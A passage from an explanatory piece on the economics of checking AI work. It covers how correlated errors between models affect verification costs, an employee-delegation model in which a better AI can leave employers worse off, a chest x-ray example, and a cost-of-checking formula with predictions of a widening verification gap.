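| Second model with unrelated errors | 32 | 4 | $36,000 |
| Second model, correlation 0.6 | 12.8 | 13.6 | $74,400 |

Using the second model is better than having the specialist read every memo only if the correlation between the two models' errors is below about 0.22. The firm can't learn the correlation from her bills, because highly correlated errors lead to fewer disagreements and so a smaller bill. To estimate it, the firm would have to send her a random sample of the memos on which the models agreed.

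The person who decides how much to check often doesn't bear the full loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. In the main example, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success instead of failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to her employer, and the employer counts only 30% of the cost of her effort.

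If she hands over the task without checking, she loses 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 from the lower chance of success, so she does this whenever the task would take her more than 1.4 in effort. The employer loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 and saves at most 1.5, so it would always prefer her to do the work herself.

A better AI system can make this worse. If its success rate rises to 70%, an employee whose effort costs 1 starts to gain by handing over the task. Her success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer is worse off by 1. This applies to employees who are so bad at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worth their time. Those who are good at it check the work, and their employer gains. Because an employee does best by handing over either all of the work or none of it, a small change in the AI or the employee can make her switch abruptly from one to the other. A client whose lawyer uses AI has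 the same problem, and she may not be able to tell whether her lawyer is good at spotting the AI's errors.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician who read 38 sets of chest x-rays. A reading counted as correct only if it was right about all 14 possible findings. The clinician was correct 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% with AI help, a difference of only two cases. The AI alone was correct 36.8% of the time. The clinician took about a third less time with AI help. Huang and colleagues don't present this as a test of the model.

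Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They expect the cost of having AI do a task to keep falling as computing power grows. The cost of checking it depends on people:

cost of checking = expert's wage × time until an error would show / expert's experience

A faulty program that crashes at once takes less time to check than an investment that takes ten years to fail. More experienced checkers work faster, but checking becomes more expensive if their experience doubles and their wage more than doubles. Catalini and colleagues consider a task safe to delegate only if the AI costs less than a person and checking costs less than the client is willing to spend. Firms that bear only part of the harm from errors will check too little and use AI even on tasks that fail this test.

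Catalini and colleagues predict that the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check will widen. One reason is that junior staff learn to recognize mistakes by doing routine work, and firms are giving that work to AI. The prediction comes from a model, not from measured checking costs. Lean proofs are a partial exception to the widening gap, since a computer does most of the checking and a person only has to read the statement being proved. Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots. They don't measure this, but the research on correlated errors gives the warning some support.
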